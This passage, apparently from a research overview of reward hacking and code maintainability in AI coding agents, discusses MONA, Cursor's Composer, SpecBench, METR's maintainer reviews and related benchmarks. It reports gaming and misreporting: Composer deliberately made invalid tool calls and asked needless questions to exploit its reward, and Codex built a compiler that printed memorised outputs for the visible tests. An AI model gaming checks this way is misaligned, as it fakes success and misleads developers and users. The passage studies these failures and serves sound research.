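MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, but a model might still cheat this way by accident or from habit. Looking further ahead also doesn't reliably earn more reward. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Only an agent that considers the whole episode is sure to find the highest total reward.

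Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and to consider MONA when they can no longer trust themselves to detect the hacking. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the test-writing experiment. The researchers used proprietary training methods that they could not share, and the code they released covers only a small gridworld, in which an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released gridworld results. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

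Heath also replaced the perfect approval in that gridworld with approval from a simple learned model. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that has barely learned to do anything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. *Do models say what they learn?* trains a language model on a variant of the loan task, so it doesn't confirm the test-writing result either.

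### Other ways to discourage trivial tests

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) encountered the same incentive when training one model to write both programs and tests, and in *Code-A1* they call it "self-collusion". If the model can see its program while writing tests for it, the reward for passing can outweigh the penalty for weak tests. This is the same trade-off as in 0.1T + γC.

MONA removes the link between the tests and the program's score. Wang and colleagues instead reverse it by training two separate models. One is rewarded more when its programs pass, and the other when its tests make those programs fail. A correct reference solution supplies the expected answers, so the second model can't increase its reward by writing tests with wrong answers. The resulting program-writing models matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. The study does not show how common self-collusion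 would otherwise be, because the researchers prevented the single model used for comparison from seeing its program while it wrote tests.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, keep a single model and repair the check on its tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and a set of tests. Let E be the list of which programs pass a particular test, and y the share of reliable tests that each program passes. The reward for the test is:

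- I(E; y), if better programs tend to pass the test more often than worse ones
- 0 otherwise

I(E; y) is the mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about the quality of the programs from the test's results. We learn nothing from a test that every program passes, so it scores 0. The sorted list would therefore score 0 if all 16 programs either sorted it or returned it unchanged.

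With this reward, a model with 7 billion parameters solved an average of 35.94% of problems across five benchmarks. The researchers also tried a simpler reward, which gave full credit to any test that all the correct programs passed, even a trivial one. The average fell to 33.91%. That was still no worse than the 33.51% scored by a model trained only to write programs, probably because reliable tests always determined the programs' scores, so the model could not raise those scores by writing weak tests.

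Both studies rely on reliable tests or reference solutions during training, which the MONA experiment deliberately does without.

Another approach changes how training combines the scores of different steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cheng and colleagues on learned judges that score each step of a model's reasoning. They identified the usual practice of adding up future scores as a main cause of reward hacking. Using the lowest future score instead greatly reduced it, because one very high score could no longer make up for a bad step. Using the lowest score would not stop the trivial tests, because the tests and the program both score well.

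### From two steps to months of maintenance

The MONA experiment shows that lengthening the horizon can cause a failure that doesn't occur with a short one. But its second step came right after the first and concerned the same small problem. No new requirements arrived, and nobody had to change the program later, so there was no delayed harm like that from the fifth copy of the tax calculation. We therefore can't infer from it whether agents would write more maintainable code if months of later work counted towards their score.

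Training an agent over several steps may reward it for writing weak tests. Coding agents can add tests to a project, and those tests may stay there for years. Suppose a developer trains an agent on ten successive tasks in the same project and scores each one partly by whether the existing tests still pass. If the agent writes weak tests during the first task, it will be less likely to break them during the other nine. To avoid rewarding this, the developer could have someone else write the later tests, or judge the agent's tests separately and give that judgement enough weight in the score.

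### Training Composer on users' reactions

Cursor has trained its coding model, Composer, on what happens after it replies to a real user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulated training can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Cursor therefore puts a version of the model into its product, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

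Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live use. With the new training, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured its own product and does not report sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to remain in the code to count. The figures are also for an older model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

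Composer also found ways to exploit the new rewards, and Jackson and colleagues describe two of them.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. For example, if success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as failures.

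Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user unnecessary clarifying questions. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

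Neither exploit needs a long horizon. A perfect check would immediately penalise a deliberately broken request or a pointless question. Cursor fixed both exploits by correcting the reward, without collecting reactions over a longer period. The two cases are therefore better evidence that misspecified rewards cause cheating than that longer horizons do.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects reactions and converts them into rewards. They argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both exploits arose because the reward did not yet capture what users want.

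Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a user might well notice that the working-days function returns 0 for most dates. A fifth copy of the tax calculation would give the user nothing to complain about, and if it stayed in the code, Cursor's measure would count it as a success. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours at a time and get feedback less often, on complete results. Users would then have more to judge at once, but the extra copy might not cause a problem until the shop's tax rate changed, which might not happen until the following year.

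## Larger programs with the same kind of visible tests

As agents work for longer, they produce more code than a developer can review, so the developer must rely more on the visible tests. Researchers at Weco AI released *SpecBench* in May 2026 to measure how misleading those tests become as programs grow. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every size, but their larger programs often failed held-out tests that combined features covered by the visible tests. The researchers call this difference reward hacking, although a lack of skill could explain much of it.

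### Measuring the gap

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that each cover one feature. It writes the program, runs the tests and revises its work over a fixed number of steps. The researchers then run the held-out tests and calculate:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests separately check joining two tables (JOIN), grouping rows (GROUP BY) and filtering the groups (HAVING). A held-out test might use all three in one query, such as this one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

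```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each command, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

The researchers argue that the held-out tests are fair because the specification already requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both the visible and the held-out tests. They conclude that any positive gap means the agent has gamed the visible tests.

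### Program size

The researchers collected about 2,000 runs from three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. They measured each task's size by the length of its reference program.

The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and does not mention the percentile.) At that rate, going from the JSON parser to the kernel adds about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

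"Short horizon or misspecified reward" suggests that larger programs have many more connections between features. Ten features form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so tests of single features cover less of what can go wrong as a program grows.

However, the small and large tasks differ in test density and programming language as well as size. Both have about 50 visible tests on average, but the large programs are about nine times as long, so they have about one visible test per thousand lines, compared with about ten for the small ones. Most of the small tasks are in Python, and none of the large ones are. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to extend the same program in stages and add visible tests in proportion to its length.

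### Weaker models and longer searches

Weaker models, as ranked by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test results. They passed almost the same share of visible tests as stronger models, but far fewer held-out tests.

More search did not reliably close the gap. In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to continue from. The researchers compared three such programs:

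- AIDE tries several branches and usually continues from the version with the best visible score.
- Linear improves one version after another and returns the last.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line but keeps the best version so far.

None of the three was consistently better. With AIDE, Codex had its highest held-out score but OpenCode had its largest gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew.

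This does not rule out the possibility that the agents simply needed more time. Once a program passes nearly all the visible tests, those tests give almost no information about the remaining bugs, so even an honest and capable agent could spend many more steps without finding them.

In an earlier study, the same team asked agents to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. It counted a case as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with an isolated speed-up exceeded the share with a speed-up in full training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Honest work can also produce this result. If a program takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which random variation in the timings could hide.

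### The memorised compiler

The clearest case of gaming came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler identified which test program it had received and produced code that printed that program's saved output.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler:

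| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of saved outputs, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| SQL database with separate commands | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

AIDE selected the table because it had the higher visible score. In *ImpossibleBench*, the score had no effect on the agent or its work. Here the score didn't change the model either, but it determined which program the search returned. A faulty check can therefore favour a shortcut even when nobody is training the model.

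The SQL database is a different kind of failure. The agent that wrote it implemented every command, but without a shared way to track columns, table aliases and running totals. The researchers describe this as a natural result of working through tests that each cover one feature, and say it is not deliberate reward hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare among the finished programs they classified. Disconnected features and missed unusual cases were much more common, especially among weaker models.

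### Does every gap mean reward hacking?

*SpecBench* claims that any positive gap shows gaming, but its account of the database conflicts with that claim. The problem is clearer in another of its examples, a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two.

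Nobody had used the benchmark's visible tests to develop this compiler, so it cannot have been written to game them. The researchers still call the gap reward hacking, because the tests used in development contained only valid programs. But used this way, the term covers any requirement the tests omitted, even one the agent overlooked.

A small gap can also be misleading. Some agents produced compilers that did not work at all, and these had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests.

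The researchers say that their measure directly applies a definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. That definition compares two policies. A proxy reward is "hackable" if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. In symbols, with J₁ as the proxy and J₂ as the true reward:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

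The two compilers fit this definition if we treat the held-out score as the true reward. The table beats the real compiler 97% to 53% on the visible tests but loses 0% to 43% on the held-out ones. A gap between a single program's two scores involves no such comparison, and it can grow even when both scores improve. If an agent improves its database from 60% on the visible tests and 20% on the held-out tests to 100% and 35%, the gap grows from 40 points to 65.

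*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking also needs a threshold for the true reward, since falling short of the best possible result is not always hacking. A natural threshold for a coding agent is what it would have achieved by working honestly. The memorised compiler falls below this threshold, because Codex had already written a program that passed 43% of the held-out tests. To judge the database, we would need to know how well the same agent could have done honestly.

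### How lack of skill produces the same pattern

Suppose an honest agent writes a program in which every feature passes its own simple test, but each has a 10% chance of failing in more complicated use. If these failures are independent, a held-out test that combines four features will pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates is 34 points. If a weaker agent's features each have a 20% chance of failing, the held-out pass rate is 41% (0.8⁴) and the gap is 59 points. If the held-out tests combine eight features, the first agent's gap rises to 57 points.

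The gap is larger for the weaker agent and grows as the tests combine more features, even though neither agent has gamed anything. These are the two main patterns in the benchmark.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that large programs are difficult for agents even without visible tests to game. Agents were given a finished program and its documentation, and asked to write code that behaved the same way. They could run the original but never saw the tests. None of the nine models, which newer ones have since replaced, passed every test on any of the 200 tasks. The models did better on small command-line tools than on large systems such as the PHP interpreter, and mostly did poorly on the same tasks. Because the tasks differ from those in *SpecBench*, we can't use this result to determine how much of the *SpecBench* gap comes from difficulty.

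Weaker agents may also check their work less. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents ran their finished program from start to finish at least once:

| Company | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6: 100% | Haiku 4.5: 80% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 53% | GPT-5-mini: 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 20% | Gemini Flash: 0% |

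These agents could presumably have run their programs, since that takes one command. Without running its program, an agent will miss any bugs that its other checks do not reveal, whether or not it is trying to game a test.

### Evidence that would separate skill from gaming

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts exploits directly and reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are much lower than the gaps of 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, although the tasks and some of the models differ.

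Direct counts also show no steady decline in gaming as models improve. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models with reinforcement learning and found that the larger and coding-specialised ones were more prone to exploit tests. Suspected hard-coding by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41%. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Luo and colleagues, however, found much less exploitation by some of the newest models. The gap clearly declines in stronger models, which would be surprising if it mainly measured deliberate gaming and is easier to explain by skill.

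The researchers added combined tests to the visible set on several tasks and kept the held-out tests the same. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could connect the features but had no sign that they needed to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when an agent has the skill but lacks the information, and can widen the gap when the combinations are difficult.

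This is the best evidence in the benchmark for separating the explanations, but the database has only 11 held-out tests, so a change of 26 points is about three tests. The gap can also shrink because the agent fails more of the new visible tests, even if it does no better on the held-out ones. It can grow either because the agent memorised the extra tests or because it found them too difficult. Researchers would need to look at the held-out score and the code as well as the gap.

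Ma and colleagues also ran their data-table experiment without the visible tests. The agents in that condition delivered real but unfinished libraries, and they cannot have left features out to pass tests they did not have. One agent that had the tests but never ran them also delivered a real library, which passed 161 of 222 tests. Other agents put some features only in the demonstration page, apparently because they were working towards the tests, since the same models could build those features into a library.

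The control also showed a milder effect. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run without access and none in the six runs with it. Ma and colleagues think the failure could be one of integrity or of competence. The agents planned around what the tests could check, but their final messages described complete libraries, as if they had not noticed what was missing.

The same control would work for the SQL database. Researchers could give the agent the full specification with no tests, with the usual tests, or with the usual tests and a request to demonstrate queries that combine features. If the held-out score were just as low without tests, the visible tests would not be the cause. If the request raised the score, the agent would have had the skill but not enough reason to use it.

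### Applying the two questions

In *SpecBench*, a "longer horizon" means a larger task, with one score for the final program. The score doesn't include later consequences, because the held-out tests run on the program as submitted and its requirements don't change afterwards. So a gap that grows with task size is not evidence that agents neglect future maintenance.

The memorised compiler, like the working-days lookup table, is a case of misspecified reward. A perfect check would rank it below the real compiler, but it would keep its 97% score over a longer horizon with the same tests. Adding new visible tests at each later stage might not help much either, because the agent could run them through GCC and extend the table automatically, with far less effort than improving a real compiler.

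The disconnected database would also fail a perfect check of present behaviour, because it already does not correctly answer queries that the specification requires. The visible tests give it the same score as a working database, so they are a misspecified reward even if the agent never meant to exploit them. Correcting the score would give the working database a higher reward, but an agent without the skill to build it would still submit the broken one.

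Over a longer horizon, which database design scores higher depends on how much effort later changes take. With the same single-feature tests, each new command could have its own code and still pass. But separate code might make changes slower, as with the five copies of the tax calculation. Suppose that a shared way to look up columns takes 0.3 more effort at first and saves 0.1 on each later change. The two designs would tie after three changes, and the shared one would score higher after the fourth, although both would still pass the tests. In that case, either a longer horizon or a better check would be enough to correct the ranking. If the separate code took no extra effort to change, only a better check would correct it.

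## Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

The held-out tests in *SpecBench* check only how a program behaves when it runs. A reviewer can also read the code, and may object to a patch that works. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how often this happens. METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

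### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one of pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether good patches fail the tests, and found only one such case among 27 tasks. The main analysis therefore assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

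The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, although they might have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style. The maintainers saw several attempts at the same task in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

The maintainers reviewed the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. They did not have the projects' automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also did not penalize patches for missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

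### Adjusting for inconsistent reviews

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the objections were probably small or subjective. To adjust for these rejections, METR divides each merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%.

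The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If reviewers do accept some bad patches, the adjustment overstates the share of agent patches that are good. Suppose half of an agent's patches are good, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 39% overall, which the adjustment raises to 57%, above the true share of 50%.

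Test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, still a substantial difference.

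The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5. When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

METR also reports each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is unrelated to the horizon of a reward. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is about 50 minutes if a patch only has to pass the tests and 8 minutes if maintainers have to accept it. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

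### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

| Reason | Typical fault | Present at submission? | Would a perfect check of present behaviour catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not solve the problem, or has bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking other code | The patch solves the problem but damages another feature | Yes | Yes |
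| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's conventions | Yes, but much of the cost falls later | No |

Rejections for failures in core functionality or for breaking other code are evidence of a misspecified reward. They made up a considerable part of all rejections, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

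Code-quality problems fit the short-horizon explanation better, but the category is broad. It includes breaches of a project's conventions that will cause extra work later and others that may never matter.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. The merge rate barely rose with Claude Opus 4, although more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. METR tested finished models, so the study cannot explain these differences.

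METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) sorted quality problems into more specific types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not properly implement the main feature. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the average time the original tasks took.

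Missing tests are a good example of a problem that reviewers can see immediately but that does harm only later. The program works today, but a programmer who breaks it next year will get no warning. However, four patches are too few to show how common each fault is, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them.

### Seeing a future cost on the day of review

A maintainer who rejects working code because it will be hard to change is predicting this from evidence already in the patch. Poor maintainability can therefore sometimes be detected within an episode, and a developer could include it in the reward without waiting for later changes to the code.

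Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a clear case. They work at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, and they had maintainers of 36 open-source projects turn their own merge standards into grading criteria. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first one, as in this simplified version:

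```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is out of date.\n";
std::cerr << "Please use the new one.\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the same place, so the output is correct. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second line will still go to the screen. The maintainer classed consistent use of the function as a "blocker", a criterion that a patch must meet to score any points, so the agent scores zero immediately for a problem that might not appear for a year.

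A reviewer who knew the shop's software could likewise object to the fifth copy of the tax calculation. The objection could lower the score within the same episode, as with the shaping and approval methods described earlier.

### How reviewers can be wrong

A reviewer's opinion is still a proxy for the extra work a patch would cause later, and METR did not follow up the rejected patches to check whether they would have caused any. Maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted, which is a reason to doubt the proxy. If those fixes caused no unusual trouble afterwards, many of the objections were unfounded.

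Knowing that an AI wrote the code also affects reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, revisions that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. Merging the tax functions would be refactoring, so a reward based on such reactions could discourage agents from making the changes that make a program easier to maintain.

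METR reduced this bias by hiding where the patches came from, but ordinary merge decisions are not blinded in this way. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed some contributions because they opposed AI-generated code or because the work looked AI-generated, and closed most without comment. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), researchers who read the discussions of rejected fixes found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections.

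Reviewers also let faults through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the ag contributions it studied. Many of the merged contributions introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely errors and poor style.

A developer who trained an agent on merge decisions would therefore reward some bad patches and penalise some good ones. The agent might also learn to write code that only looks maintainable to a reviewer.

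### Limits of the study and newer results

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Each agent had one attempt at a task and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Some rejections may therefore reflect standards that nobody had explained to the agent.

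The human fixes in the sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 study. Such small fixes leave little room for bad structure, so the sample may understate maintainability problems in larger pieces of work.

Newer models still fail many criteria that maintainers have written. In June 2026, the best model on FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses different and larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, although both had scored more than 50% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. The score is an average over five runs, and a patch that fails any blocker gets zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The score therefore does not estimate how many patches a project would merge.

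Cognition is reporting on its own benchmark, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) found a similar ranking on 100 other tasks. The grading for these tasks also includes criteria for what a maintainer would refuse to merge, and it allows partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so scores on ordinary work would probably be higher.

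Neither benchmark shows whether METR's gap has closed, because both apply written criteria, whereas METR's maintainers judged each patch afresh. Both also combine present and future faults in one score. For instance, Cognition's newest criteria penalise an agent that fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug in a related part of the program. That fault is already present at submission, whereas `LOG_WARNING` might cause trouble later.

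### AI-written code in real repositories

Researchers can also study problems that appear later by following code after a project has accepted it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public repositories. Each commit carried an explicit sign that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had contributed to it.

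The researchers ran static analysis, which looks for known warning signs without running the program, on each changed file before and after the commit. If a new warning appeared on a changed line, they counted it as an issue that the commit had introduced. They found 484,366 issues, spread over 9.1% of the commits:

- 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change. One example is an error handler that silently ignores every error.
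- 6.0% were correctness issues, such as using a variable that the program never defines.
- 4.7% were security issues, such as building a file path from unchecked input.

The same set of commits removed slightly more code smells than it added, but added more correctness and security issues than it removed.

Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of each repository, where 105,364 (22.7%) were still present. The share varied little with age:

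| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If issues disappeared at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. Perhaps programmers remove most issues soon after the commit or not at all, but the age groups also come from different projects and periods. Individual cases varied widely. A maintainer fixed one bad error handler within hours, while an undefined variable in another project lasted 42 days. The figures are approximate because an issue counts as gone even if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, they found that the automatic method had correctly classified 84.8% as surviving or gone.

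These data cannot show why the agents wrote the code. A handler that ignores every error could come from a test suite that never triggers an error, a reward that leaves out later debugging, a lack of skill or a developer's hurried instructions. The study also has no human comparison. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so Liu and colleagues did not think they could reliably identify purely human commits. An issue that survives for a year may also have caused no trouble in that time.

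A program could flag all of these issues on the day of the commit, so a developer could penalise them within the episode. Penalising them would help only if the warnings predict later difficulty.

### Does agent code last as long as human code?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agents with people by following 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and recording when somebody first changed or deleted each line. When every pull request counted equally, programmers modified agent lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same repository. When every line counted equally, so that a few very large pull requests dominated, the rates did not differ significantly. About a third of the modifications were bug fixes in both groups.

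Other studies have reached different conclusions, partly because they measure differently. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 versions of the analysis. In 15 of the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with human code across repositories, programmers modified Devin's code sooner. That number fell to three, no more than chance would produce, when the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together. For code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, nearly all the versions suggested that it survived longer than human code.

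Even a reliable measure of code survival would be a poor guide to maintainability. The fifth copy of the tax calculation would look like a success, as it would in Cursor's count of edits that remain in users' code. The better patch would immediately replace the four older copies, and the study would record those lines as modified early.

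## Agents that must extend their own code

Making an agent extend its own program gives more direct evidence than studying old commits, which record only what later programmers happened to do. *SlopCodeBench*, released in March 2026 and revised since, does this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, and hides the tests from the agents. The agents' code usually became more tangled and repetitive as they added to it.

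### Living with an early choice

Each problem has three to eight checkpoints. The agent starts the first checkpoint with a written specification and an empty folder. It starts each later one with an extended specification and the folder from the previous checkpoint. It has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code.

The specifications describe only what a user sees, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code. Hidden tests cover the new features, error handling and everything from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues argue that a benchmark must not replace the agent's code with a reference solution between stages, because the agent would then not have to deal with the consequences of its earlier design decisions.

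One problem is a tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code. For example, `print($X)` should match a call to `print` and record what is inside the brackets.
4. Select parts of a program by rule, and fix the matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

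A loop that opens every `.py` file and runs a regular expression on it is a good solution to the first checkpoint. But if the agent writes Python's details into that loop, it has to rework them at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The third checkpoint requires more rework, because regular expressions match text and the agent now needs a parser, which works out how the code is structured. An agent that had separated the search from the details of each language could add a new language in one place, but this design would have taken more work than the first checkpoint required. In one run, a single function grew to 117 lines and handled every kind of rule inside one loop.

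### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use "structural erosion" for complexity that collects in a few functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. The "mass" of a function f also depends on its number of lines of code (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

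Erosion is the share of the program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of all functions with CC > 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the shop's order program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_total` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `print_invoice` | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| `apply_discounts` | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only `apply_discounts` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 97, or 0.74. The agent then splits it into two functions, one with a complexity of 6 and 16 lines, the other with a complexity of 7 and 25 lines. Their masses are 24 and 35, but neither function's complexity exceeds 10, so erosion falls to 0. The program still makes the same decisions, so a fairly small change in the code can cause a large change in erosion.

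Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns. A line counts only once, even if several rules flag it. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 of those lines are both flagged and duplicated, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.40.

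The two measures detect different problems. Five copies of the tax calculation, each in its own simple function, would raise verbosity but leave erosion at 0.

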